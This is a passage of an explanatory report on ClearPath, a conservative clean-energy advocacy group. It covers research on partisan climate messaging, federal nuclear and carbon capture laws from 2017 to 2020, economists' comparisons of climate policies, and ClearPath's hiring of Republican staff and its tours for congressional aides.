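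The videos also had a favorable audience. Grist reported that the advertisers aimed them at conservatives whose climate beliefs were in the middle of the range, and Goldberg said such people are easier to persuade. He and his colleagues did not measure how long the effect lasted or try the ads in heavily Republican districts.

The experiment cannot show how much of the effect came from the speakers. Keys talked about military bases threatened by rising seas, so viewers heard a new argument from a trusted speaker. To separate the two influences, the researchers would have needed another group that heard the same words from, for example, a Democratic politician.

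The ads also told Republicans directly that climate change was real and caused by humans. Faison originally set out to do the same, but gave up within a year. The best field evidence on conservative messengers therefore supports the approach ClearPath abandoned, and is of little use in judging the one that replaced it.

Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018), in *Psychological Barriers to Bipartisan Public Support for Climate Policy*, tested how much support for a climate policy depends on which party sponsors it. In 2014 they surveyed a national panel of 1,056 people, including 433 Republicans. Each person read about a carbon price supposedly proposed in Congress. It was either cap-and-trade, which people associated with Democrats, or a revenue-neutral carbon tax, which returns the money it raises and had some prominent conservative supporters. The researchers also varied which party was said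 to back the proposal.

Both Democrats and Republicans preferred whatever their own party had proposed, whether it was a carbon tax or cap-and-trade. A policy's conservative history therefore did not keep Republicans from favoring it less when Democrats proposed it. Inglis, one of four former members of Congress the researchers interviewed, had once described his early opinion of climate change similarly, saying he knew only that "Al Gore was for it, and therefore I was against it."

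The policy mattered a great deal in Campbell and Kay's experiment but much less than the sponsor in Van Boven and colleagues' experiment. These results don't necessarily conflict, because both policies in Van Boven's experiment were carbon prices. His team did not ask anyone to choose between a carbon price and money for reactors. A Republican sponsor can make a carbon price more acceptable to Republicans and still leave it less popular than a subsidy.

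Writers disagree about who turned climate change into a partisan cause. Many blame the fossil fuel industry and conservative media. The Breakthrough Institute's *How Liberal Elites Have Cued Climate Polarization* stresses the role of prominent liberals, whose support signaled to conservatives that the cause wasn't theirs. The institute itself favors technological solutions, so the argument suits it, but Van Boven's results are compatible with both accounts.

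People might respond better to a source that shares their politics partly because they feel a sense of oneness with it. Carpenter and Cruz (2026) studied this possibility in *Oneness and Climate Reasoning Bias*. Their data fit this explanation, although other models might fit as well.

Republicans also respond to what they think other Republicans believe. Van Boven's team ran a second survey in 2016, asking 1,065 people to rate their agreement with statements about climate change from −3 to 3. Republicans averaged 0.67 but guessed that their party averaged 0.41. When Benjamin Lyons and Ariel Hasell (2024) told Republicans that more than half of their fellow Republicans supported climate policy, participants' own support rose briefly, according to SciCommBites' *Americans Want Climate Policy*.

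The table sorts the main experiments by what the researchers changed, but the experiments also measured different outcomes. Campbell and Kay, like Goldberg's team, measured beliefs about climate change, which ClearPath does not try to alter.

| Experiment | What changed | Outcome | Result among Republicans or conservatives | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campbell and Kay, 2014 | Policy | Agreement with climate science | 55% with a free-market remedy, 22% with regulation | The NESS |
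| Bernauer and McGrath, 2016 | Message | Support for climate policy and willingness to act | No significant effect | *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy* |
| Wolsko and co-authors, 2016 | Message | Environmental attitudes and behavior | Shift toward protecting the environment | Pacific Standard |
| Van Boven and colleagues, 2018 | Sponsoring party, type of carbon price | Support for the proposal | More support when Republicans proposed it | Van Boven and colleagues |
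| Goldberg and colleagues, 2021 | Messenger and message | Beliefs about climate change | 7 to 16 points higher with ads | The Journalist's Resource |

No experiment in the table tests ClearPath's whole approach, in which a conservative group asks Republicans to fund low-carbon technology and doesn't mention warming. The closest evidence suggests that the policy and the messenger matter more than the wording, so a group that kept asking for emissions limits would probably gain little by describing them as innovation.

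### Why ClearPath's polls cannot show persuasion

ClearPath's own evidence came largely from polls, including its 2015 poll on Republican support for clean energy. Faison also relied on the claim that swing voters who cared about clean energy were easier to persuade than others.

Many Republicans may well have been open to the subject. In surveys by Van Boven and colleagues, who were not working for an advocacy group, 70 percent of Republicans in 2014 and 63 percent in 2016 believed in climate change by the researchers' measure. But a poll records what people say on one occasion. If seven in ten Republicans tell a pollster that they like clean energy, they may have liked it before ClearPath existed, and they might have said the same after hearing about rising seas. To learn whether ClearPath's message persuaded anyone, a pollster would have to give it to a randomly chosen half of the sample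 and compare the two halves.

The wording of the questions affects the answers too. Sherman and Van Boven report in *The connections—and misconnections—between the public and politicians over climate policy* that the parties agree more when a survey explains what climate change is than when it only uses the term, and more on whether climate change is happening than on whether it should be a major priority. In a Pew survey of 13,749 adults cited by The Journalist's Resource, only 10 percent of Republicans and people leaning Republican called addressing climate change a top concern.

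An advocacy group that pays for a poll chooses the questions and decides whether to publish the results. It can give a misleading impression without being dishonest, for example by accurately reporting that most Republicans believe in climate change even if hardly any treat it as a top concern.

Calling swing voters "easier to persuade" is a stronger claim, because it is about how they would respond to a message. Surveying them isn't enough to test it, since people are poor judges of what would change their vote, and questions about energy make the issue seem more important than it will on election day. The control groups Faison promised for his 2016 ads could test it properly, but a successful ad still would not show whether voters had responded to the wording, the policy or the Republican candidate.

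A poll can help persuade people even though it can't measure persuasion. Lyons and Hasell changed some Republicans' answers by telling them what other Republicans thought. A ClearPath lobbyist does something similar by showing a congressman that his voters like clean energy. The poll may also make the congressman less afraid of a primary challenger, a concern survey participants don't have.

### From voters to lawmakers and their aides

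Almost all of this research is on members of the public, while ClearPath mainly tries to influence lawmakers and their staff. Unlike survey participants, who answer anonymously and risk nothing, members of Congress vote in public and have to defend their votes to party leaders, donors and primary voters, who may be much more conservative than the average Republican in a survey.

When Bob Inglis was first in Congress, from 1993 to 1999, he was a vocal climate skeptic. After he returned in 2005, family members persuaded him to acknowledge climate change publicly. He opposed cap-and-trade, calling it a big tax increase, and proposed a revenue-neutral carbon tax instead. He was a conservative messenger, and some conservative economists liked his policy. In 2010 he lost his primary badly to a Tea Party candidate, and he later said that his heresies had included calling climate change real and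 wanting to act on it. He named other heresies too, so his climate position may not have decided the race, but other Republicans could still conclude that it was dangerous.

In the experiment by McCright and colleagues, a single opposing message lowered belief in climate change. A Republican office hears opposing messages from lobbyists and constituents throughout a debate. Aides also read the bills, and an aide who knows that a measure caps emissions will not mistake it for a research program because its sponsor talks about innovation. Framing may therefore matter even less in a congressional office than in a survey.

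But innovation framing could affect how legislators vote even if it changes no voter's mind, and surveys of the public would not detect that effect. A senator may already want to vote for a clean-energy program for local reasons and need only an explanation that sounds conservative. Inhofe complained in 2005 that a nonbinding statement gave senators cover, and innovation framing may do the same for Republicans who support clean energy. Testing this would mean comparing the votes of members who have such an explanation with those of similar members who don't.

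There is little direct evidence on politicians. Van Boven and colleagues interviewed four former members of Congress, two from each party. The four said Republican opposition grew as people came to associate climate change with Democrats such as Gore, which is consistent with the experiment on party sponsorship. Former members can speak more freely than serving ones, but four people cannot represent Congress, and two of them had left it by 1993.

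Sherman and Van Boven describe politicians and voters as influencing each other through what each believes about the other, and activists and the media as strengthening or weakening that influence. Most Republican voters could favor a policy while their representatives assume they don't. ClearPath could then succeed by correcting the representatives' mistake, without persuading any voters. It could also fail even when voters agree with it, if their representatives worry more about a minority who vote in primaries.

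## 2017 to 2020: laws for nuclear power, carbon capture and energy research

Republicans controlled the White House and both chambers of Congress in 2017 and 2018, then lost the House. From 2017 to 2020, Congress approved five measures in ClearPath's chosen fields: two nuclear laws, a larger tax credit for carbon capture, a program to build demonstration reactors and a broad energy research law. None of them required power plants to emit less carbon dioxide. Rich Powell, by then ClearPath's executive director, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that 2018 had been a "record year" for clean-energy innovation policy and that conservatives had led the way.

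### Reactors

A company with a new reactor design has to test its fuel and materials, build a first unit and get a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, which charges fees for its reviews. Congress helped with the testing and the fees in the *Nuclear Energy Innovation Capabilities Act of 2017*, which President Trump signed in September 2018. The act authorized a National Reactor Innovation Center to help companies try out privately funded reactors at government sites. It also required the Energy Department to build a source of fast neutrons, high-energy particles that engineers use to test how materials hold up inside some advanced reactors. The deadline for deciding whether the country needed this source had passed nine months before Trump signed the act. The deadline for finishing it was the end of 2025, if practicable.

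LegiScan's *Nuclear Energy Innovation Capabilities Act of 2017* also describes grants to help developers pay NRC fees. The first two sponsors it lists are Mike Crapo, an Idaho Republican, and Sheldon Whitehouse, a Rhode Island Democrat.

The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act, which Trump signed in January 2019, required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to write a licensing framework for advanced reactors, set milestones for its decisions and explain more clearly how it set its budget and fees. John Barrasso, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the bill with four other Republicans and three Democrats. It passed the House by 361 to 10, according to the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act (NEIMA)*. The NRC released its final rule for advanced reactors in March 2026, more than seven years after the act was signed,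 according to Nucleation Capital (2026), an investor in nuclear companies.

Senators gave different reasons for supporting the 2019 law. Whitehouse said new reactors could help with "serious climate threats." Deb Fischer of Nebraska cited affordable electricity and cutting red tape. James Inhofe, who had tried in 2005 to block a nonbinding statement in favor of emissions limits, praised the bill for reviving the nuclear industry and did not mention the climate. Faison had predicted in 2016 that people could agree on clean energy without agreeing on climate change, and these senators did. But their agreement was on making reactors easier to license, which Inhofe could support without giving up anything he had defended in 2005.

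Neither law supplied the money for a full-size reactor. Congress began to do so in its spending bill for the 2020 fiscal year, which gave the Energy Department $230 million to start the Advanced Reactor Demonstration Program. The U.S. Department of Energy (2020) set aside $160 million of this for two reactors, with the companies sharing the cost. In October it chose TerraPower and X-energy, gave them an initial $80 million each and expected them to demonstrate their reactors within five to seven years, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's award announcement. The department intended to spend $3.2 billion on the program over seven years if Congress kept providing the money, according to the National Reactor Innovation Center's *Natrium, Xe-100 Are DOE's Picks for Advanced Nuclear Reactor Demonstrations*.

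ClearPath has received money from the climate network of Bill Gates, who was connected to the program as a co-founder of TerraPower. ClearPath was interested in nuclear power before it received those gifts, so they don't explain its interest, but they are a reason to seek assessments of the program's merits from sources other than ClearPath.

### How the carbon capture credit works

A company that captures carbon dioxide can pump it deep underground for permanent storage, or sell it. Since 2008 the federal government has rewarded both with a tax credit called 45Q, after its section of the tax code. For each metric ton, the company subtracts a fixed amount from its tax bill.

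The original credit was small, at about $23 a ton for storage in 2019. It was also due to end once companies had claimed it for 75 million tons, so a company planning a project could not know whether any credits would remain when the project opened. By May 2019 companies had claimed the credit for nearly 63 million tons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Tax Credit for Carbon Sequestration (Section 45Q)* (2020).

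Four senators introduced a bill to replace these terms: Barrasso, Whitehouse, Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican, and Heidi Heitkamp, a North Dakota Democrat. It had 24 cosponsors from both parties, according to *45Q Background* (2018). Congress included the bill, known as the FUTURE Act, in a budget deal that Trump signed in February 2018. For new equipment, the law set these terms:

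- The credit for storage rises in steps to $50 a ton in 2026.
- The credit for other uses, including oil production, rises to $35 a ton.
- A project can claim the credit for 12 years after it starts operating.
- Developers had to begin construction before 2024.
- A power plant has to capture at least 500,000 tons a year, although some smaller industrial facilities can qualify with 25,000.

If stored carbon dioxide escapes, the company may have to return the credit. The law also let the owner of the equipment claim the credit, even if someone else ran the plant. This made the credit more useful to electric cooperatives and city utilities, which often owe too little tax to use the credit themselves. An outside investor with a large tax bill could own the equipment and claim the credit instead.

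The lower credit covers enhanced oil recovery, in which companies pump carbon dioxide into an aging field to force out more oil. Some members of Congress saw this credit as a subsidy for fossil fuels. The objection mattered in practice because in March 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service, the United States had no large commercial project injecting carbon dioxide only to store it. Petra Nova in Texas, the country's first industrial-scale coal plant with carbon capture, sent its carbon dioxide to an oil field.

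Companies also had to wait for guidance from the Internal Revenue Service. *Capito, Whitehouse, Barrasso, and Cramer Press Treasury Secretary Mnuchin to Issue Regulations*, from the Office of Senator Shelley Moore Capito, records one complaint about the delay. The agency issued its first guidance in February 2020, when about a third of the period for starting construction had passed, but that guidance did not settle what counted as secure storage. In December 2020 Congress moved the deadline for starting construction to 2026, and it expanded the credit again in 2022.

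### What $50 a ton does at two plants

Suppose two power plants each emit 1 million tons of carbon dioxide a year and could capture all of it, one for $40 a ton and the other for $90. With a storage credit of $50 a ton, the first plant's owners would install capture equipment, because they would spend $40 million a year and receive $50 million. The public would pay that $50 million a year, or $600 million over 12 years. The second plant's owners would lose $40 million a year by capturing their carbon dioxide, so they would keep emitting it, which costs them nothing.

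A carbon price of $50 a ton would lead to the same decisions about capture equipment. The first plant would capture its emissions for $40 a ton instead of paying $50, and the second would pay. But the second plant's owners would owe $50 million a year, and the government would collect money instead of spending it. The owners could reduce their bill in other ways, such as running the plant less or replacing coal with gas. The 45Q credit gives them no reason to do either, because it pays only for tons that a company captures.

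Unlike a fixed credit or carbon price, a cap would guarantee a limit on the two plants' total emissions. With permits for only 1 million tons, the plants would have to halve their combined emissions, most cheaply by having the first capture its carbon dioxide and the second hold the permits. If officials then lowered the cap to zero, the second plant would have to pay $90 a ton for capture, find a cheaper way to eliminate its emissions, or close.

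Research could lead the second plant to capture its carbon dioxide even without a limit on emissions. If better equipment cut the cost of capture there from $90 to $45 a ton, the owners would claim the credit too, and the public would pay another $50 million a year. The credit therefore costs the public more as the technology improves and more plants use it. It also runs out after 12 years. The owners would then save money by turning the equipment off, unless they could sell the carbon dioxide or faced a carbon price or a limit on emissions.

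Government forecasters did not expect many plants to respond. In February 2020 the Treasury estimated that 45Q would cost $2.3 billion from 2020 to 2029. At $35 a ton, that would pay for about 66 million tons over the decade, roughly what six or seven plants of this size could capture. Congress's tax analysts expected a cost of less than $50 million a year through 2023, no more than the first plant would claim at the full storage rate.

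### The Energy Act of 2020

Lisa Murkowski of Alaska, the Republican who chaired the Senate energy committee, had been trying to pass a broad energy law since 2015. On ClearPath's website, Powell, Kersey and Nelson (2021) recount her attempts. The Senate passed the first bill, and negotiators agreed on a version for both chambers, but the House adjourned without voting on it. The second never reached the Senate floor. In February 2020 Murkowski and Joe Manchin of West Virginia, the committee's senior Democrat, brought up a third, the American Energy Innovation Act. It stalled because senators could not agree whether to add limits on hydrofluorocarbons, powerful greenhouse gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners.

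That December, Congress passed the Energy Act of 2020, a compromise between the House and Senate bills, as part of a 5,000-page spending law. The act contained all or part of 37 Senate bills, according to the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Energy Act of 2020*. Much of it concerned clean firm power, meaning low-carbon electricity available at any hour, such as nuclear or geothermal. It authorized six large carbon capture demonstrations and set up a program to supply the special uranium fuel that many advanced reactors need. It also covered energy storage, cleaner factories, and wind and solar power, which Faison had once said he would leave to liberals. Powell and his coauthors expected more than 20 commercial-scale demonstrations by the mid-2020s.

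The act mostly authorized spending. An authorization creates a program and sets how much Congress may give it, but the program gets the money only when Congress passes an appropriation. The annual amounts that the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, an advocacy group, lists for the reactor demonstrations add up to $2.14 billion over five years, but later Congresses could provide less. Powell and his coauthors said Americans would benefit from the act "once fully funded and implemented, of course."

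Republicans presented the law much as Faison would have. *A Smart Clean Energy Package*, a Republican fact sheet from the House Science Committee, said that the act "focuses on innovation and not government mandates." It put the act's cost at $35 billion, compared with $208 billion for the House Democrats' bill, and said the act would reduce reliance on China for minerals. ClearPath Action publicized an analysis by the research institute Resources for the Future, which found that lowering the cost of the technologies in the proposed legislation could be worth billions of dollars a year, mostly through lower electricity bills.

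But the same spending law did contain a limit, a phase-down of hydrofluorocarbons, the issue that had stalled Murkowski's bill in the spring. Powell and his coauthors counted the phase-down as part of the Energy Act and called it "perhaps the largest climate provision." They also counted the extension of 45Q, although the Congressional Research Service's *The Section 45Q Tax Credit for Carbon Sequestration* places it in a separate division of the spending law. The Senate committee's summary of the Energy Act lists neither provision.

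By ClearPath's own account, the biggest climate gain in the package may have come from a limit on refrigerants. This is only weak evidence against the idea that Republicans will support only innovation, because members of Congress were voting on a huge bill that also funded the government and provided pandemic relief, and few would have voted against it over refrigerants. Their votes also don't show that they would accept a limit on carbon dioxide from coal, oil and gas.

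### ClearPath's part in the laws

On its website, ClearPath says it worked with hundreds of lawmakers on "the most significant energy laws of our generation." That work could range from writing a bill to sending a letter of support. Testimony, endorsements and staff biographies show ClearPath's role more precisely.

Faison testified about advanced nuclear power to a Senate spending panel in September 2016, and Powell testified to a House energy subcommittee in January 2018, according to ClearPath's list of events. The most relevant testimony was Powell's to a House Appropriations subcommittee in November 2019, early in the fiscal year for which Congress created the reactor demonstration program. He was the Republican witness, according to *Powell Testifies at House Approps Climate Hearing* (2019), which ClearPath Action sent to its subscribers.

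By February 2020 he had testified for Republicans at five hearings on climate change in about a year. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that at each one he acknowledged "the reality and the severity" of the problem before turning to solutions, even though in 2016 ClearPath had stopped asking Republicans to agree about climate change. The invitations show that Republicans trusted him to speak for their side, but not whether his testimony changed any bill.

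ClearPath's endorsements usually appeared alongside many others. ClearPath Action signed a joint letter supporting Murkowski's 2020 bill with 38 other organizations, including the Environmental Defense Fund, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the Lignite Energy Council, a coal industry group. The Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee reproduced the letter in *What They're Saying*. The signers wrote that more would have to be done about climate change but didn't specify what. Such broad support makes it hard to credit any one group with the result.

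Other groups advocated expanding the 45Q tax credit before ClearPath did. The Carbon Utilization Resource Council's *CURC Helps Secure Carbon Sequestration Tax Credits* (2018) says that this industry group helped win the original credit in 2008, six years before Faison founded ClearPath, and had tried to strengthen it ever since. The Carbon Capture Coalition's *U.S. Budget Bill Includes Landmark Carbon Capture Tax Credit* (2018) describes support from industry, labor and environmental groups. Faison's documented contribution was praising the sponsors after the bill passed. In West Virginia Executive's *Capito, Heitkamp Announce Bipartisan Carbon Capture Technology Bill Signed Into Law*, he said this kind of cooperation could give the country a "much-needed technological edge over China."

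ClearPath did more on the Nuclear Energy Leadership Act, which Murkowski and Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced in 2019. The bill, which later became part of the Energy Act, proposed a ten-year plan, a supply of fuel and goals for reactor research. ClearPath joined eight other organizations in supporting it, made a video explaining it and helped hold a Capitol Hill briefing on nuclear policy with the Energy Department.

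The best evidence that ClearPath influenced the wording of a law is the work of its former employee Spencer Nelson. He spent four years at ClearPath, where he built its nuclear and innovation programs, then joined Murkowski's committee staff in 2019. ClearPath (2021), which announced his return to the organization a month after the Energy Act became law, described him as "largely the pen and lead negotiator" on the act for the Republican majority. The Breakthrough Institute's biography, *Spencer Nelson*, calls him a lead architect of the act.

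These descriptions are plausible, because committee aides write such bills, but ClearPath was praising someone it had just hired. Nelson was also working for Murkowski at the time, on a project she had started years before he arrived. He may still have mattered a great deal, because ClearPath had paid him to spend four years on reactors and energy research, and an aide with that experience knows which programs to propose and how to word them.

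| Measure | ClearPath's documented work | Others involved | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Energy Innovation Capabilities Act, 2018 | Faison's testimony on advanced nuclear power in 2016, before the bill | Senators from both parties, including both from Idaho | ClearPath, LegiScan |
| 45Q expansion, 2018 | Statement of praise | Industry, labor and environmental groups | West Virginia Executive, Carbon Capture Coalition |
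| Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act, 2019 | Statement of praise | Nuclear industry groups, Third Way, Clean Air Task Force | Senate Environment and Public Works Committee |
| Advanced Reactor Demonstration Program, 2020 | Powell's testimony to a spending subcommittee | Energy Department | ClearPath Action, U.S. Department of Energy |
| Energy Act, 2020 | Endorsements, a nuclear policy briefing, and a former employee who drafted much of the text | 38 other groups that signed the letter for the Senate bill | Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee, ClearPath, ClearPath |

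### The dispute between Doniger and Powell

The Natural Resources Defense Council, a large environmental group, worked with ClearPath to get more money for some clean-energy technologies. David Doniger, a senior strategist there, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy in 2020 that the cooperation had been effective and he wanted it to continue, but he complained that ClearPath stopped at funding. He called research money "a building block in a climate strategy" and the laws of 2018 baby steps. He said the problem would remain until governments put limits on carbon emissions that eventually fell to zero or below.

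Powell replied that ClearPath worked only on energy solutions and considered regulation a problem. He said the main difficulty for new clean energy was often that "the government is standing in the way."

He had a point about reactors. A company cannot sell electricity from a plant that the NRC has no suitable process for licensing, and Democrats such as Whitehouse agreed that the licensing process was out of date. But making new plants easier to build does not oblige anyone to clean up or close an old one. In the two-plant example, the $90 plant keeps emitting carbon dioxide because capture costs more than the credit pays, not because a regulator prevents capture.

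MIT Technology Review raised nearly the same objection with Powell in an interview, asking why an existing plant would install carbon capture if it would still be an added cost even if research made it cheaper. Powell called 45Q "a pretty rich incentive" and thought it would be plenty for new plants, but he was unsure that it would be enough for many existing ones. He planned to see how far the credit brought costs down and then reconsider. This is a reasonable way to develop a technology, but it sets no date by which the second plant has to change.

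Powell opposed a carbon tax partly because he thought it would be very hard to sell, especially to conservatives. He also said models showed it would mainly get utilities to replace coal with gas, add some renewable power and save energy. In his view, a tax would make traditional energy expensive, when the aim should be "making clean energy cheap."

Yet in the same interview, Powell cited the shift from coal to gas as America's great success in cutting emissions. By his figures, the Energy Department had spent $500 million on shale gas research and the government another $10 billion on a tax credit. Power-sector emissions had since fallen 27 percent from their 2005 level, with at least two-thirds of the drop due to shale gas. If replacing coal with gas is a success when subsidies cause it, it is hard to see why it should count against a tax. About 95 percent of the public money in his example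 also went to the tax credit rather than to research.

### What the economists found

One way to test the dispute is to compare the costs of different policies for the same cut in emissions. The economists Carolyn Fischer and Richard Newell did this in 2008 with a model of the American electricity sector. The model has two stages, so research and experience in the first can make renewable power cheaper in the second.

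*What's the Best Way to Promote Green Power*, an article in Resources, compares the cost of six policies for reducing emissions. A price on emissions was the cheapest, followed by a performance standard for emissions, a tax on fossil-fuel power, a required share of renewable power, a subsidy for renewable power and a research subsidy. The article calls the research subsidy "by far the most costly single policy for reducing emissions."

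A research subsidy doesn't encourage utilities to burn less coal today or customers to save electricity. New technology then has to produce the whole reduction in emissions later, which takes a very large research effort. Under a carbon price, companies start with the cheapest ways to cut emissions.

This supports Doniger's case against relying on research alone, but it tests ClearPath's approach less directly. Fischer and Newell modeled renewable power, not reactors or carbon capture, and they tested a pure research subsidy, whereas 45Q pays for each ton a company captures. They also ranked the policies as if a government could choose any of them. Knowing that a carbon price was cheaper would have been little help to a senator choosing in 2018 between the 45Q expansion and nothing.

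Fischer and Newell saw a role for research money. They found that a combination of policies cost less than any one alone, because emissions are not the only problem to solve. Companies also do less research than would be worthwhile for everyone, since rivals can learn from a better turbine without paying to develop it. A carbon price doesn't fully correct this. In The Hamilton Project's *A US Innovation Strategy for Climate Change Mitigation*, Newell later proposed an economy-wide price on greenhouse gases, permanent tax credits for research, and about twice as much federal money for climate research, or roughly $8 billion a year.

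*The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) reached a similar conclusion with a model of the whole economy. Producers in the model can use clean or dirty inputs, and policy can steer inventors toward improving one or the other. The best policy in the model combines a carbon tax to deal with pollution and subsidies to redirect research. With the subsidies in place, the tax doesn't have to be as high as it would be alone.

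Some of Acemoglu and colleagues' results favor ClearPath's side. If clean inputs can replace dirty ones easily enough, the government needs to intervene only for a time, because inventors eventually prefer clean technology without further help. Doniger's permanent limits might then become unnecessary. But the researchers also found that a later start means a longer period of slow growth, so a country that spends ten years on research subsidies while it waits for support for a carbon tax would prolong that period.

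Prices can also encourage innovation directly. *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics* (Dechezleprêtre and Hémous, 2022) reports ample evidence that inventors respond when fuel or energy becomes more expensive. Making dirty energy expensive can therefore help make clean energy cheap, although Powell contrasted the two approaches.

### Technology that spreads abroad

The best argument for ClearPath's approach is that a reactor that produced cheaper electricity than a coal plant could reduce emissions even in countries with no climate policy. An American cap would limit only American emissions, while demand for energy is growing fastest in poorer countries that Congress cannot regulate. Powell told MIT Technology Review that it was unlikely, and "a little bit unfair," to expect developing countries to choose clean energy over cheap energy. He wanted the United States to serve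 as a test bed until clean energy cost no more than the alternatives.

Some environmentalists shared this hope. The Clean Air Task Force predicted in its *CATF Statement on Passage of 45Q Legislation* (2018) that the credit would help make carbon capture affordable around the world, as similar incentives had done for wind and solar power.

Powell's argument is much stronger for nuclear and geothermal power, which could eventually win on price, than for carbon capture. The comparison with wind and solar is weaker for capture because a buyer who has never thought about the climate may still want a solar panel for the electricity, while capture equipment only adds to the cost of running a plant. If American projects brought that cost down to $20 a ton, a foreign plant emitting a million tons a year would still have to spend $20 million a year on capture. Unless an oil company bought the captured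 carbon dioxide, the owners would need a subsidy, a carbon price or a limit on emissions to make the equipment worthwhile.

Cheaper technology would spread abroad whether a subsidy or a carbon price led American companies to develop it. In an earlier version of their paper, Acemoglu and colleagues divided the world into a richer North and a poorer South, and found that action by the North alone might be enough to avoid a global disaster if clean inputs can replace dirty ones easily enough. This is close to what Powell hoped for, but they had environmental regulation in mind.

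## How ClearPath recruits and trains Republican staff and lawmakers

Spencer Nelson spent four years at ClearPath, helped draft the Energy Act of 2020 as a Senate aide, and then returned to ClearPath. In September 2022, as a ClearPath managing director, he testified about energy storage to the committee he had worked for, according to *Testimony of Spencer Nelson* (2022).

ClearPath wants more conservatives to have careers like his. It hires experienced aides from Republican offices, takes working aides to see reactors and laboratories, and pays younger people to spend a year in Congress. Its chief operating officer, Andrea Steiner, said "In DC, people are policy" when ClearPath (2024) announced its fellowship program.

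### Senior staff

Rich Powell ran ClearPath until May 2024, when he left to lead the Clean Energy Buyers Association, a business group. Cama (2024) reports in *Longtime conservative energy group leader steps down* that Powell had been chief executive since 2014, but the foundation's 2015 tax filing listed him as chief operating officer.

His successor, Jeremy Harrell, had joined in 2017 after more than ten years advising Republican leaders in Congress, according to a biography from Resources for the Future. From 2019 to 2023 he also chaired the U.S. Nuclear Industry Council, a trade group, so he represented nuclear companies while ClearPath was asking Congress to help them.

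Lisa Epifani became head of policy in December 2024. She had been counsel to the Senate energy committee under Pete Domenici, the chairman who considered a mandatory climate plan in 2005 but dropped it. She also worked in George W. Bush's White House and Energy Department, and later for Chevron and Google (ClearPath, 2024). In March 2026 the Export-Import Bank, a federal agency that finances American exports, appointed her to its advisory committee (ClearPath, 2026). Three months earlier, ClearPath Action's *The Rundown 2025* (2025) had listed renewing the bank's legal authority among its priorities for the year, so Epifani advises an agency whose future her employer is trying to influence.

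Alex Fitzsimmons has moved between government and advocacy more than the others. According to ProPublica's *Alexander Nicholas Fitzsimmons*, he was once policy director at the Institute for Energy Research, the sister organization of the American Energy Alliance, which compared government support for chosen industries to cronyism. He then worked in the Energy Department during President Trump's first term, and ClearPath hired him in December 2020. He later returned to the department as chief of staff to Energy Secretary Chris Wright, according to a podcast from the Center on Global Energy Policy.

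In October 2025 Wright made Fitzsimmons acting under secretary. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Alex Fitzsimmons*, he oversaw the applied energy offices and the financing programs, which support many of the technologies ClearPath promotes. But he had been a senior official at the department before ClearPath hired him, so it is hard to say how much ClearPath contributed to his rise.

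| Person | Before ClearPath | At ClearPath | Afterward | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich Powell | McKinsey | Chief executive until May 2024 | Clean Energy Buyers Association | Cama |
| Jeremy Harrell | Adviser to Republican leaders in Congress | Joined in 2017, chief executive since 2024 | Still there | Resources for the Future |
| Lisa Epifani | Senate energy committee, Bush White House, Energy Department, Chevron, Google | Head of policy since December 2024 | Still there | ClearPath |
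| Chris Tomassi | Senator Mike Enzi of Wyoming, two Senate committees | Head of government affairs | Still there | ClearPath |
| Emily Henn | Six years in the House, most recently with Representative Carol Miller of West Virginia | Outreach to the House since 2025 | Still there | ClearPath |
| Alex Fitzsimmons | Institute for Energy Research, Energy Department | Senior program director from December 2020 | Energy Department | Center on Global Energy Policy |

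Five of the six had worked in Congress or a Republican administration before they joined. Tomassi had been the main aide on Environmental Protection Agency matters for the Senate committee that sets the agency's budget. Henn had handled tax and energy for a senior member of the House committee that writes tax law, including 45Q. Both were already interested in energy policy when ClearPath hired them.

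Fitzsimmons and Nelson show that people also move from ClearPath into government, but it is hard to tell how often because ClearPath's *Press Releases* lists dozens of hires since 2017 and few departures. In the last three months of 2025, ClearPath hired aides from the offices of Miller, Senator Dave McCormick of Pennsylvania and Representative Jim Baird of Indiana. Its hires from industry include a former ExxonMobil engineer and a former Tesla analyst.

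ClearPath says Republicans in Congress have too few aides who know energy policy. It made that shortage slightly worse by hiring three experienced aides in one season, although former aides can still advise their old colleagues.

Some recent hires specialize in lobbying and communications. In August 2026, Bill Meierling became chief external affairs officer. He had worked for trade associations representing vending and franchise businesses, and for the American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes model bills for conservative state legislators. Harrell said Meierling would "sharpen how we tell the story of American energy leadership" (ClearPath, 2026).

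### Trips for congressional aides

ClearPath began its Clean Energy Innovation Academy, a series of briefings for congressional staff, in 2020. The first trip took ten aides to Illinois in August 2022. They saw the control room, turbines and spent fuel pool at the Braidwood nuclear plant and toured Argonne National Laboratory, as Reynolds (2022) described on ClearPath's website. They also heard from Oklo, which is developing small reactors, and Antora Energy, which stores energy as heat for factories.

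Seven aides went to Cleveland in 2023, according to ClearPath Action's *The Rundown* (2023). In 2024, eight Senate aides visited a nuclear plant, a national laboratory and the fusion company Helion in Washington State, and twelve House aides went to Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Ten aides went to Iceland in 2025 to see geothermal plants and equipment that captures carbon dioxide from the air. Attendance on these five trips totaled 47, though some aides may have gone more than once.

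The Oak Ridge trip is the easiest to follow because House travel disclosures include its schedule, ClearPath's *Clean Energy Innovation Academy (CEIA)* (2024). The aides flew from Washington on a Tuesday morning in October. On the bus from the airport, a ClearPath director briefed them on how nuclear power could reduce emissions and the state of the industry. They then spent about five hours at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where they toured a center for 3D printing and other manufacturing research, a research reactor and a laboratory that develops TRISO fuel, a tougher form of nuclear fuel made of coated particles. They also heard a presentation on fusion and saw Frontier, then the world's fastest supercomputer.

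ClearPath invited the laboratory, the Tennessee Valley Authority (a federal power company) and the nuclear companies X-energy, Kairos and Centrus to dinner. Each guest was to explain how federal programs had helped its technology. X-energy had a strong interest in the subject because the Energy Department had chosen it in 2020 for one of the two demonstration reactors.

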